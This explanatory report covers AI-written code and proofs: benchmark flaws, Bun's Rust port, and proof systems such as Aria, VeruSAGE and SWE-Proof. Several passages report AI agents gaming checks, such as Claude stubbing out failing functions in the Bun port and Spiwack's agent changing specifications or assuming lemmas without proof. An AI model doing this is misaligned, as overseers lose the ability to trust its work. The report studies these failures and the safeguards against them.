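Benchmarks for coding models have the same weakness because they also use tests to score programs. Amrollahi and colleagues recount that when researchers added tests to HumanEval, an early benchmark, about a third of the solutions that had passed turned out to be wrong. Tests can also reject correct code, which was one of two reasons OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI had created this set of 500 problems in 2024 by having software engineers screen the original SWE-bench.

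OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. In 59.4% of them, engineers found serious flaws in the tests or the task description. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features it had not asked for. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the full benchmark, so the best score at the time, 80.9%, was probably close to the highest a model could reach without luck or prior knowledge.

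The other reason was that models had learned about some of the problems in training. Every model OpenAI tested for this could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task did not call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from a later release of the software.

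OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken as well.

### The Bun port

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, because Rust's compiler rules out many memory errors. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, and the translation took 11 days. Nobody could read a million new lines in that time, so Bun's existing test suite became the main standard of correctness. This was possible because the tests are written in TypeScript and could run against either version (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*).

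On Linux the suite makes about 1.39 million checks in 60,624 tests. Sumner merged the Rust version after it had passed on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted, and he had confirmed by hand that the tests really ran. Separate Claude sessions also compared the new code with the Zig original and looked for faults. These reviews mattered because Claude, when asked to get the code to compile, replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. It stopped after Sumner changed the instructions and told the reviewing sessions to reject elaborate excuses for workarounds.

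By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. That is about one per 28,000 lines of the original, which seems very good for such a fast rewrite, though it counts only known regressions. In one, Claude had left a placeholder value in a size setting, which lowered the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects needed. In another, a line of code ran in debug builds but disappeared from release builds, because Zig and Rust treat similar-looking assertions differently.

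A test suite used in this way also misses old bugs that no test covers. Claude copied an off-by-one error from the Zig code, and the lower file-name limit then made it reachable. Rust's bounds check stopped the program before it could write outside its memory. The new version does fix 128 bugs in the last Zig release, including several memory leaks.

Sumner, who works for Anthropic, reports that Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 17. Willison (2026) checked this independently and found the names of 563 Rust source files inside an installed copy of Claude Code. After the merge, Bun's developers set up continuous fuzzing of its parsers, the parts that read code and data files. The fuzzer has run them 100 billion times, leading to about 15 proposed fixes. If 100 billion independent runs had produced no failures, they would have bounded the failure rate at about 3 × 10^-11 per run,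 but only for the inputs that the fuzzer generates.

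## Proving code correct with AI-written proofs

Unlike tests, a proof covers every permitted input, but writing one by hand is slow. AI agents now write many proofs in minutes or hours.

### Preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants

FM-Agent writes its preconditions and postconditions in English, but formal verification needs an exact notation. In Hoare logic, {P} C {Q} means that if the precondition P holds before the code C runs, and C finishes, the postcondition Q holds afterwards. Proving that C finishes requires a separate argument.

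For code without loops, a tool can work backwards from the postcondition Q. Given {x > 0} y := x + 1 {y > 1}, the tool replaces y in Q with x + 1, which gives x + 1 > 1. It then has to show that x > 0 implies x + 1 > 1. This implication is a *proof obligation*, a statement about numbers that contains no program code.

Loops are harder because nobody knows in advance how often they will run. The proof needs a *loop invariant*, a statement I that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. If B is the loop condition, then `{I and B} body {I}` implies `{I} while B do body {I and not B}`.

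Here is binary search for a value t in a sorted list a with n entries, where the division rounds down:

```
lo = 0;  hi = n - 1
while lo <= hi:
    mid = (lo + hi) / 2
    if a[mid] == t:  return mid
    if a[mid] < t:   lo = mid + 1
    else:            hi = mid - 1
return -1
```

The precondition is that the list is sorted. The postcondition is that the program returns a position that holds t, or returns −1 and t is not in the list. A suitable invariant is that lo ≥ 0, hi ≤ n − 1, and every position that holds t lies between lo and hi. This leaves five things to prove:

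1. *Start.* The range from 0 to n − 1 covers the whole list, so the invariant holds.
2. *Safe access.* Whenever the program reads a[mid], mid is a position in the list. This follows if lo ≤ mid ≤ hi.
3. *Each pass.* If a[mid] < t, every entry up to mid is also smaller than t, because the list is sorted. Moving lo to mid + 1 therefore discards no copy of t. The same argument in reverse covers hi.
4. *End.* When lo > hi, no positions are left between them, so t is not in the list and −1 is correct.
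5. *Termination.* Each pass raises lo or lowers hi, so the range eventually becomes empty. This also relies on lo ≤ mid ≤ hi.

With unbounded integers, lo ≤ hi means that lo + hi lies between 2 × lo and 2 × hi. Halving gives lo ≤ mid ≤ hi, and the proof succeeds.

With signed 32-bit integers, the proof must also show that lo + hi fits into 32 bits. The invariant does not guarantee this, because in a list of two billion entries it allows lo = 1.5 billion and hi = 1.6 billion. Their sum usually wraps around to −1,194,967,296, which makes mid −597,483,648.

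Writing the midpoint as lo + (hi − lo) / 2 fixes both the program and the proof. For the same values, hi − lo is 100 million and mid is 1.55 billion. No intermediate result is larger than hi, which already fits in 32 bits, so the new proof obligations hold for every permitted lo and hi.

The repaired program can still fail if it is translated into Rust, which uses unsigned integers for list positions, so they cannot be negative. If t is smaller than every entry, the search reaches mid = 0 and then tries to set hi to −1. A Rust verifier would reject that line, although it is correct with signed integers.

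### Automatic verifiers and proof assistants

Dafny, Verus and SPARK are automatic verifiers. Dafny is its own programming language, Verus works on Rust, and SPARK works on a subset of Ada. The programmer writes the conditions and invariants next to the code. The tool turns them into proof obligations and passes these to an *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether certain logical formulas can be satisfied. The solver looks for values that would make an obligation false, and if it can show there are none, the obligation holds. Sometimes it needs a hint, such as an intermediate assertion or a *lemma*, a smaller statement with its own proof.

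When an obligation fails, the tool gives the agent the line and the condition it could not prove, and sometimes a counterexample such as the two values above. But if the solver runs out of time, the agent can't tell whether the code is wrong, the specification is wrong or the solver just needs a hint.

In proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, the agent writes the proof itself as a series of commands, called *tactics*. After each tactic, the proof assistant displays what remains to be proved. If a tactic fails, the agent gets the failed step, an error message, the open goal and the facts available for proving it. This takes more writing, but the agent can see exactly where the proof failed. The two kinds of tool overlap, since Isabelle can also call SMT solvers.

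In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) gave the same agent the same task with two kinds of verification tool, Rocq and Dafny. The agent had 30 minutes to write and verify an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of RISC-V, an open processor design. With Rocq, it finished 1,859 lines of definitions and proofs, which a translation tool turned into C++. With Dafny, it wrote 2,070 lines but did not finish, because it kept rewriting conditions after timeouts that gave little information about what was wrong. This was one task with a short time limit, so it is weak evidence about Dafny in general. The Rocq proofs do not cover the translation tool or the 88 lines of C++ that handle input and output.

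Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* that detailed feedback matters. They ran their Rocq-based system on seven specifications for data stores, first with full error reports and then with only "accepted" or "rejected". The system succeeded in 20 of 21 runs with full reports, but in only one without them. On 189 smaller tasks in Lean, the number solved fell from 176 to 110.

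Automatic verifiers can still work well with agents. *AxDafny* (2026) reports gains of 25% to 33% over 15 rounds of repair in Dafny. *APAS-VERUS* (Milnes, 2026) describes using AI to write Rust code for all 121 algorithm variants in a textbook, 81 of them parallel, and then verifying the code in Verus.

### An agent and a proof checker in a loop

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes Aria, a system built around an ordinary coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. Aria removes a lemma's proof from a Rocq file, keeps the statement and asks the agent for a new proof. The agent reads the definitions and earlier lemmas, and often finds a similar lemma and adapts its proof. Aria then checks the file with Rocq. If a step fails, the agent gets the line, the error and the open goal, and tries again in the same conversation, up to 30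 times. Aria also stops any step that runs longer than 300 seconds, because some tactics never finish.

An agent that can edit the file can get Rocq to accept the file without proving the lemma. It could delete the lemma, replace it with a weaker one, or mark it as "admitted", which makes Rocq accept it without a proof. Aria blocks edits that admit a lemma or add an *axiom*, a statement that Rocq takes as true without proof. After each turn, it also checks that the lemma is still there and unchanged.

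Aria's main test was Iris, a library for reasoning about concurrent programs that share memory. Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in the library's four core modules, 79.2% of them on the first attempt and the rest within 28 retries. It also proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries and all 318 lemmas in a library on regular languages. Earlier AI systems had proved only about one in eight of those 318.

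These results are impressive, but they are limited evidence of how well Aria would handle new software. The developers of Iris had already divided the subject into 4,257 lemmas, each with the earlier lemmas it needed, and finding that division is a large part of the work on a new proof. The model had probably also seen many of the original proofs in training. Kan and colleagues answer that, apart from trivial one-line cases, Aria's proofs differ from the originals. Aria also proved all 72 lemmas in a set from an unfinished Lean version of Iris, in under two hours. This is better evidence because nobody had yet proved those lemmas in Lean, although Rocq proofs of the same material existed.

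### Proofs of systems software

*VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 849 proof tasks from eight verified Rust projects, including a memory allocator, a storage system and an operating system, with the original proofs removed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 81% of the tasks with just a short prompt, the Verus verifier and a program that detects cheating. A set-up with many specialised agents helped a weaker model, o4-mini, but Sonnet 4.5 did better without it.

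An agent with an 81% success rate leaves some functions unproved, but the verifier reports which ones, so people know where to spend their time on tests and reading. In code review, by contrast, when a reviewer finds 72% of the bugs, nobody knows where the other 28% are.

Failed proofs can also expose mistakes in the specification. Atmosphere, the operating system among the eight projects, had ten unproved lemmas in one file. Sonnet 4.5 produced a fully verified file but pointed out that five of the lemmas needed changes, and Atmosphere's developers agreed on all five. One lemma stated that after removing the first entry of a list, no copy of that entry is left. This is false for the list [1, 1]. After several failed attempts, the model found this counterexample and added the condition that the list has no duplicates.

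Sonnet 4.5 did worst on a controller for Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many machines, completing only 37% of the tasks. Many of these proofs needed an invariant stronger than the property being proved. In binary search, for example, proving that "mid is always inside the list" also requires keeping track of lo and hi. For a large system, finding the stronger invariant can be the hardest part of the proof.

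Newer models have probably passed these scores. On a different set of 100 software-verification tasks in Lean, *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 solved 96 tasks unaided and all 100 with the paper's system. The software around the model made a large difference. With that system, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 100 tasks in Codex but at most 70 in OpenCode, another coding agent. Scores also depended on which axioms a proof could use. Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 tasks under the benchmark's own rules but only 89 under a stricter axiom rule.

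### Two systems for seL4

Two 2026 systems used much smaller models on theorems from seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write a whole Isabelle proof in one go, with an explanation of each step. It proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems and 53.88% of 451 theorems from three other projects. A model of this size can run on a company's own computers, which matters if the code is secret.

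He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, reached 77.6% with another 7-billion-parameter model, on a different and larger set of seL4 theorems, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Their system searches for a proof one step at a time:

- The model proposes 128 possible next steps from each promising point in the proof, and Isabelle tries them.
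- The system repairs some rejected steps, for example by replacing the name of a lemma that does not exist with a similar one that does.
- Other tools look for counterexamples to the remaining goals, and the system drops any goal that turns out to be false.
- If the search fails, Sledgehammer, Isabelle's link to automatic provers, tries to finish from the best points reached.

One of the theorems gives a test for whether adding two signed machine words overflows, the same problem as in binary search. The model proposed 8,445 proof steps for this theorem. Of these, 44.2% led to duplicate goals, and the tools found counterexamples to 52.3% of the rest.

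Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3% of the theorems, so the model almost doubled the success rate. But the system mostly proved theorems with short human proofs. Its success rate fell to about 20% when the human proof was longer than ten lines, and the human proofs of the theorems it proved made up only 36.2% of all human-written proof lines.

He, Li and colleagues also estimate that the system saves 79.8% of expert effort if people write the beginning of each proof it cannot do alone. This is probably too high, because the estimate counts a one-line theorem as much as a very long one, and nearly all of the saving comes from theorems the system proves without help. The 36.2% is a better guide to how much work is left.

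### Writing the program and its proof together

All of these tests started from finished code. For new software, an agent can write the code and the proof together, and change the code when it can't complete the proof.

Agarwal and colleagues did this for key-value stores, databases that keep copies of the same data on several machines. The specifications state what users may see when messages arrive late or out of order. One, "read your writes", requires that a user who saves a value sees the change when reading it back.

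Their system begins with a rough program and proof, with placeholders for some parts. Rocq can check such a file as long as the parts fit together, so a bad design can show up early. The agent then fills in the placeholders one by one. If it gets stuck on a lemma, a second agent suggests smaller lemmas. If the whole design seems hopeless, the second agent proposes a new one and the work starts again.

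The system's first design for Chapar, a published specification, kept all the data on each machine in one large object. Every step of the proof therefore had to handle all keys and messages at once, and the proof stalled. The system then switched to a separate small table for each key, which split the proof into one easy case per key. When the researchers made the system settle on the code before starting the proof, it failed on Chapar in all three runs.

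The system met all seven specifications in at least two of three runs, while Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 each met only two. In a separate test, Codex wrote 100 programs without proofs for each of four specifications, and the researchers checked the best program from each hundred. Only one of those four programs was correct, and none were correct when Codex was given a description in ordinary language instead of the formal specification.

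In one run, the system produced a store that rejected every attempt to save data. This satisfied the specification because an empty store cannot contain inconsistent data, and Rocq accepted the proof. For that run, the researchers had switched off the complete system's audit step, which looks for trivial solutions like this.

Agents have also written much larger verified programs, including a garbage collector for the OCaml language. A garbage collector frees memory that a program no longer needs. If OCaml's collector frees memory that is still in use, it can corrupt almost any OCaml program. According to F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, the agents wrote more than 100,000 lines of code and proof for the collector in F*, a verification language that relies on an SMT solver. The resulting C code can replace the collector in OCaml 4.14.0, and its developers have tested it with that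 version's compiler. Agents also wrote a similarly long verified implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic.

If the proof checker is sound, people don't need to read the 100,000 lines of proof, and probably nobody will. Someone still has to read the theorems and judge whether they describe a correct garbage collector, and the F* developers warn that agents can easily produce more than people can review.

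### Cost compared with hand proof

| Task | Experts | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chapar key-value store | 9–12 months | 10 hours, $148 |
| One Iris lemma | hours or days for a hard one | 5.4 minutes on average, 4.7 hours for the hardest |
| One seL4 theorem | often hours to days for a complex one | under 10 minutes for 58% of those proved |
| Ten unproved Atmosphere lemmas | unfinished | 12 minutes, $11 |

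The expert figures are rough estimates, and in every row people had already written the specification or the lemmas. The seL4 row excludes the theorems that the system failed to prove, which were mostly the longer ones. These problems cannot fully account for a drop from most of a year to ten hours. However, the comparison does not extend to all of seL4, which took 20 person-years, because no AI system has proved the whole kernel in these tests.

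Proofs are still expensive compared with ordinary AI-written code. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) describes building a small SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, by writing only the specifications and leaving the code and proofs to an agent. Spiwack guesses that the proofs cost about a hundred times as much to generate as the code. Spiwack often used up a week's AI allowance in less than two days. The work went much faster than writing the program and its proofs by hand, but probably not faster than writing the program alone.

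Part of the cost comes from overly long proofs. In the VeruSAGE tests, the median human proof had 9 lines and the median proof by Sonnet 4.5 had 24. In one example, 16 of the model's 17 lines were unnecessary because Verus could do those steps by itself. A program can shorten such proofs by deleting lines and running Verus again.

Using smaller models is another way to save money. In *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), a smaller, specially trained model solved 49% of the VeruSAGE tasks, compared with 54% for Sonnet 4.5. But Sonnet 4.5 had reached 81% when it could run Verus and edit the proof freely, so switching to a smaller model in a restrictive set-up may lower the success rate by more than the comparison suggests.

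### When the code or the prover changes

A proof applies to one version of a program. After the code changes, the proof checker has to run again, and it may reject the old proof even if the new code is correct. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often this happens. They made 458 small changes to the code of 185 Lean tasks and used Lean to confirm that each new version behaves exactly like the old one. Then they checked the old proofs against the new code.

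Moving all or part of a function into a helper function broke most of the proofs, though naming the function's result before returning it broke none. After the move to a helper, only 4.3% of the human-written proofs still worked, compared with 13% to 27% of the proofs by three specialised AI models. A proof usually breaks because it starts by replacing the function's name with its code. After the change, that code is only a call to the helper, so the next step, which was written for the old code, fails.

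Most of these failures were easy to repair. Adding the helper's name to an existing command fixed 109 of the 139 proofs where Mandiga and Li could try this. The human proofs came from short, simple functions, and none of the AI models had more than 32 billion parameters, so the comparison between people and AI may not apply to large projects or leading models. The changes were also small, while a larger change, such as the new data layout for Chapar, can require a largely new proof.

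The prover can change too. Verus has improved so much in two to three years that many human-written hints in the VeruSAGE projects are no longer needed. But an SMT solver can also start to fail on an obligation after a change that makes no logical difference to it. Agents seem useful for this maintenance. Spiwack found that they update all the proofs affected by a code change and add missing lemmas in other files, which people find tedious. Spiwack also cites a whole verified garbage collector that was ported from one version of F* to another with the help of agents, which still took a lot of work, but considerably less than a manual port. In *Proofs Promptly*, Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues also describe using agents to port and refactor verified code, though they call their account anecdotal.

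If nobody installs code without a valid proof, a broken proof delays a correct change but does not let a wrong one through. The danger is that an agent will repair the proof by changing what it proves. Spiwack's agent altered specifications, assumed lemmas instead of proving them, and once copied the whole program to avoid proving that a new version was correct. A changed theorem is easy to overlook among thousands of lines of new proof, so Spiwack recommends keeping the important theorems separate, with very short proofs, to make any change to them stand out.

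## Writing the specification

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has no entries in the wrong order. Adding "the output contains the same values as the input" rules out that program but still allows one that turns [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. The usual condition to add is that the output is a *permutation* of the input, meaning it has the same entries, each as many times as before, in any order. A program that meets this condition and the ordering condition sorts correctly.

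### Four ways to get it wrong

A specification is *too weak* if a wrong program can meet it, as the empty-list program does here. It is *too strong* if it rules out correct programs, for example by requiring every entry to be larger than the one before. No program can rearrange [2, 1, 2] that way. People usually discover this mistake when the proof fails, although an agent may spend hours on the proof first. A precondition that is too strong is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds but covers too little. If a proof assumes a list without duplicates, the program may do anything with [2, 1, 2].

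A specification is *vacuous* if every program meets it. This happens when the precondition contradicts itself, for instance by requiring a list to be empty and to have a first entry. No input satisfies such a precondition, so no program can violate the specification.

A specification can also leave out a property. The two sorting conditions, for example, set no limit on running time. In cryptography, running time matters for security too, because an attacker who can time a computation may learn something about the secret key. A flaw called KyberSlash came from a division whose duration depended on secret data. The results were correct, so a proof about results alone would not have ruled it out. Developers at Cryspen, a company that makes verified cryptographic software, found the flaw in other people's code while verifying their own, according to slides from the OpenSSL Conference. They use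 a separate check to forbid operations such as dividing or branching on secret values. The check does not cover timing leaks that the compiler adds later.

| Fault | Example for sorting | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | "The output is in order" | Plant faults in a correct program, or take a version known to be wrong, and confirm that verification fails |
| Too strong | "Each entry is larger than the last" | Try sample inputs with their correct outputs, and correct programs written in other ways |
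| Vacuous | "The list is empty and has a first entry" | Find an input that satisfies the precondition, and confirm that the program can reach every assertion |
| Property left out | No limit on running time | Have people or AI auditors compare the specification with what the user asked for |

*Adversarial auditors* can help with all four. These are people or models whose job is to break the specification, for example by writing a wrong program that still passes verification. Like every other check, they may miss a property that nobody wrote down.

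### Specification bugs in Amazon's verified code

Experts make these mistakes too. Amazon Web Services had used 169 small proofs, covering over 20,000 lines, to verify aws-c-common, a C library that many of its other libraries rely on. Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year adapting the proofs to other verification tools. They reported in *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) that they found no new bugs in the library but several in the specifications.

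One assertion could never run because it came after a condition that required a number *a* to be both less than *b* − 5 and at least *b* + 5. The verifier therefore had nothing to check and reported no error. Amazon's code-coverage check had missed the problem, possibly for years. Priya and colleagues found the unreachable assertion with a tool that tests whether the program can reach each assertion.

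Another specification was too permissive. It described a buffer with a capacity (the space reserved for it) and a length (the space in use). A buffer may have no memory behind it only if its capacity is zero, but the specification allowed this whenever its length was zero. A buffer could therefore count as valid with a capacity of 100 bytes and no memory. The error did not affect the existing proofs because other preconditions guaranteed that the memory was there. When Priya and colleagues reported it, Amazon audited its code and found many related problems.

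A third bug was in a simplified version of a function that deletes an entry from a table. Amazon had substituted this version for the real function to keep one proof small. It did not reduce the count of entries, and this hid a mistake in the specification that used it.

The library itself held up, which is reassuring. But Priya and colleagues found these bugs using tools and careful reading, and they do not know how many remain.

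### AI-written specifications for short functions

Researchers can also use sample inputs and planted faults to measure how well AI models write specifications. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had six models write Rocq specifications for the 164 short problems in HumanEval. They then tested each specification on specific inputs and outputs. A model had to prove that the specification allowed the correct outputs, about 756 per problem. The researchers also planted faults in the reference program to produce wrong outputs. If a proof showed that the specification allowed a wrong output, the specification was too weak.

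The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28% of the problems, and DeepSeek-V3.1 passed on 1%. These scores reflect the models' ability to write proofs more than their ability to write specifications. Even when experts had written the specifications, the best model proved all the correct outputs for only 30.5% of the problems. A failed proof does not show that a specification is wrong, so the scores are best treated as lower bounds on how often the models specified the problems correctly. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

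CLEVER, another benchmark based on HumanEval, is stricter. A model must write a Lean specification and prove it equivalent to a human-written reference, then write the program and prove it correct. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed 1 of 161 problems.

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three newer agents on CLEVER and asked them to explain each failure. The cause was often an error in the reference specification. The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 specifications, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. An earlier study using property-based tests had flagged only 18.

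For another 13 problems, the description had more than one defensible reading, and the agent chose a different one from the reference. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to list every reasonable reading of 105 problems. Of its 290 candidates, only 15 matched the reference. Comparing specifications with a single reference therefore rejects some good ones. It can also accept bad ones, because any two specifications that no program can meet are logically equivalent.

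Over several attempts, Claude wrote a valid specification for 159 of the 161 problems. The agent itself judged which specifications were valid. Sosso and colleagues inspected its judgments, but the CLEVER team did not confirm them. Still, the result suggests that leading models can specify a short, self-contained function quite well.

### SWE-Proof: specifications for 500 real issues

Most programming work starts from a vague request about a large project. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) built formal specifications for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that OpenAI had stopped using. Each issue is a real bug report or request, paired with hidden tests and the fix that the project accepted.

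In one issue, Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, cut off part of some histograms because it calculated the plot's limits from a thinned-out set of points. The specification for the fix requires that every point lie inside the computed box and that each side of the box touch at least one point. Without the second condition, a box that was far too large would meet the specification.

The fix calls an existing function that supplies the points. Verifying every function that a fix calls, directly or indirectly, would take far too much work, so SWE-Proof describes unchanged functions with axioms instead. Here the axiom is that, with thinning switched off, the function returns exactly the original points. An agent drafts each axiom, and a fuzzer runs the real function to look for an input that violates it. The agent revises the axiom if the fuzzer finds such an input or if the axiom is too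 weak to complete the proof.

Ma and colleagues built each specification for three verification tools: Nagini, which works on Python; Velvet, which is built on Lean; and Lean itself. Nagini needed 264 axioms, while Lean needed only three because it can usually express the called function in full. For 350 of the issues, none of the tools needed axioms.

The agents that wrote the specifications could see the accepted fix, the old code and the tests. Each specification then had to pass a series of checks, which Ma and colleagues call gates:

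- The accepted fix, rewritten in the verifier's language, must pass verification, and the old buggy code must fail.
- Most versions of the fix with a small planted fault must fail.
- The rewritten fix must give the same results as the real Python code on at least 100,000 generated inputs.
- AI auditors look for correct programs that the specification rejects and wrong programs that it accepts. The final collection has 16,118 such test programs, and the verifier gives the right verdict on all of them. That is less impressive than it sounds, because any wrong verdict sent the specification back for revision.
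- Other auditors attack the axioms, compare the rewritten fix with the Python one step by step, and check whether the specification gives the fix away.

Ma and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the issues without the hidden tests. The last two rows that involve specifications are averages over the three tools.

| What the agent had | Patches that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The issue only | 85.0% |
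| The issue, a verifier and instructions to write its own specification | 84.8% |
| The issue and the location of the fix | 88.2% |
| The issue, a verifier and a correct specification | 95.1% |

Many of the patches that passed were still doubtful. For each one, an AI auditor looked for an input on which the patch behaved differently from the accepted fix. Excluding the patches for which it found one lowered the pass rate from 85.0% to 58.2%. This 26.8-point drop is a share of all 500 issues. It amounts to nearly a third of the passing patches, though Ma and colleagues describe it as about a quarter. Some of the excluded patches are probably fine, because where an issue leaves a case open, a different answer from the accepted fix may be just as good. The auditor may also have missed some real faults.

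Writing its own specification did not help the agent. In a separate test, Opus 4.8 wrote specifications from the issue and the project alone, and only 56% passed an audit by three AI auditors. The specifications were mostly right about the functions they described, but the usual problem was that they were incomplete, and 42.5% of them left some of the required behaviour unconstrained. If a fix involves three functions and the specification describes one, an agent can prove that one correct and still get the other two wrong.

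The CLEVER results look much better, probably because the description there already identifies the function to specify. In SWE-Proof the agent has to work that out, and if it misreads the issue, the mistake is likely to end up in both the code and the specification. The audits fit this explanation. When the agent's patch did not resolve the issue, 92% of the specifications it wrote for itself failed the audit, compared with 51% when the patch did resolve it.

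A correct specification raised the pass rate by ten points. About three of those may come from learning where the fix belongs, and some of the rest probably comes from requirements that the issue never mentioned. In scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user proposed capping a threshold at one, but the accepted fix set it to infinity and the hidden test required that. The specification therefore had to mention infinity, which nobody could have inferred from the issue. Ma and colleagues list between 11 and 37 cases like this for each tool, or 2% to 7% of the issues. The ten points therefore overstate what an agent could gain from the issue alone, though recording such requirements is a large part of a specification's purpose.

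Specifications in structured English raised the pass rate even more, to 97.8%, but it fell to 80.0% when an auditor found differences from the accepted fix. With the formal specifications, requiring a verified implementation that matched the patch lowered the pass rate by only 0.9 points. Ma and colleagues conclude that only a formal specification can close the gap left by the tests. This is plausible, but the patches in the two groups were checked differently. Those in the English group had to match the accepted fix itself, which may include behaviour that the formal specifications do not cover.

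### Where SWE-Proof's guarantee stops

SWE-Proof is meant to guarantee that if an implementation passes verification, the equivalent Python patch resolves the issue. Ma and colleagues name three boundaries where the guarantee depends on tests and audits instead of proof.

1. *From intention to specification.* No proof can show that a formal statement matches what somebody meant in ordinary language. SWE-Proof treats the issue, the tests and the accepted fix as evidence of the intention, so it can inherit their mistakes, including the flaws that OpenAI's audit found in this benchmark.
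2. *From axiom to existing function.* A fuzzer can refute an axiom but cannot prove it. If an axiom is false for some rare input, the proof may be worthless for that input.
3. *From verified code to Python.* The verifier checks a rewritten version of the fix, while the project runs the Python patch. For Velvet and Lean, an agent also has to translate the rewritten version into Python so that a program can compare the two. Ma and colleagues consider this translation the weakest link.

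If the rewritten fix and the Python code agreed on 100,000 randomly drawn inputs, the 3/n rule for tests would bound their disagreement rate at about 3 in 100,000. Over the whole benchmark, 129.8 million comparisons produced no disagreement, but they are spread over many functions. The evidence that the proof applies to the code that actually runs therefore comes only from tests.

Some changes don't fit this kind of specification. Ma and colleagues also tried 266 Python tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where fixes are about ten times as long, and succeeded with all three tools on 242. In 22 of the others, a statement about computed values could not distinguish the new code from the old. Sixteen of these tasks only moved or renamed code, and the other six changed things like how a program calls a function. Specification is much more limited for a model's weights, for which nobody has a specification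 of correct behaviour.

### What "verified" covered in Cryspen's libraries

A public dispute in 2026 was about how much of a library people should take "verified" to cover. Cryspen's library libcrux includes ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* (Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues, 2024) describes how Cryspen proved that its ML-KEM code computes the right results and never stops with an unexpected error. In late 2025, libcrux turned out to produce wrong results on certain platforms without warning.

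Symbolic Software, a security company, wrote about this and several new bugs in February 2026. In its first post, Symbolic Software (2026) objected to Cryspen's promise of the "highest level of assurance", which customers could take to mean that the code had no bugs.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen answered that the proofs cover only the verified modules. Everything else needs testing and review, including the compiler, the system libraries and the code that connects the modules. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) accepted personal responsibility for the platform bug, which was in an unverified fallback routine, but added that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Bhargavan also wrote that the developers of HACL*, an older verified library, had twice found bugs in its specifications in nine years.

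The reply, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, reported two wrong specifications and a false lemma in ML-KEM. One of the specifications had a rounding error. To round a division to the nearest whole number, a program first adds half the divisor. Compression in ML-KEM divides by 3,329, so its specification correctly added 1,664. Decompression divides by a power of two, but its specification also added 1,664. When the divisor was 2, this turned 0 into 832 instead of 0. The other specification left out a mathematical transformation. The lemma stated that numbers of up to 12 bits, which can be as large as 4,095, fit into a single bit.

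In both cases where the specification was wrong, the code was right, so trying to prove that they matched should have failed. Nobody saw a failure because Cryspen's build settings accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. Cryspen's status page still listed the modules as verified. Decompressing zero should give zero, so testing that one input would also have exposed the rounding error.

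A later post by Symbolic Software (2026) describes a more serious kind of mistake in Cryspen's proofs for ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. The proofs rely on axioms about certain fast processor instructions, and one of these axioms was false. A proof based on a wrong specification establishes the wrong statement, but one that relies on a false axiom may establish nothing, because false assumptions can be used to prove almost anything.

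*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), Symbolic Software's full paper on the dispute, counts thirteen vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Nine were in unverified code, including the platform bug, which caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. By this count, none was a fault in running code that had a complete and correct proof, so Bhargavan's statement holds if "verified code" means only such code. But somebody who relied on the status page would have believed that Cryspen had checked proofs it had skipped, so Symbolic Software's criticism seems right on this point. Kobeissi found the same types of gap in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but reports that how well the two projects document their limits and run their proofs automatically "varies significantly".

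People also disagree about how much harm the bugs could do. The libcrux maintainers rated one group of fixes low severity in their GitHub advisory (2026). VulnCheck scored the same group 8.7 out of 10 in *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* (2026), based on the risk that an attacker could make the software unavailable.

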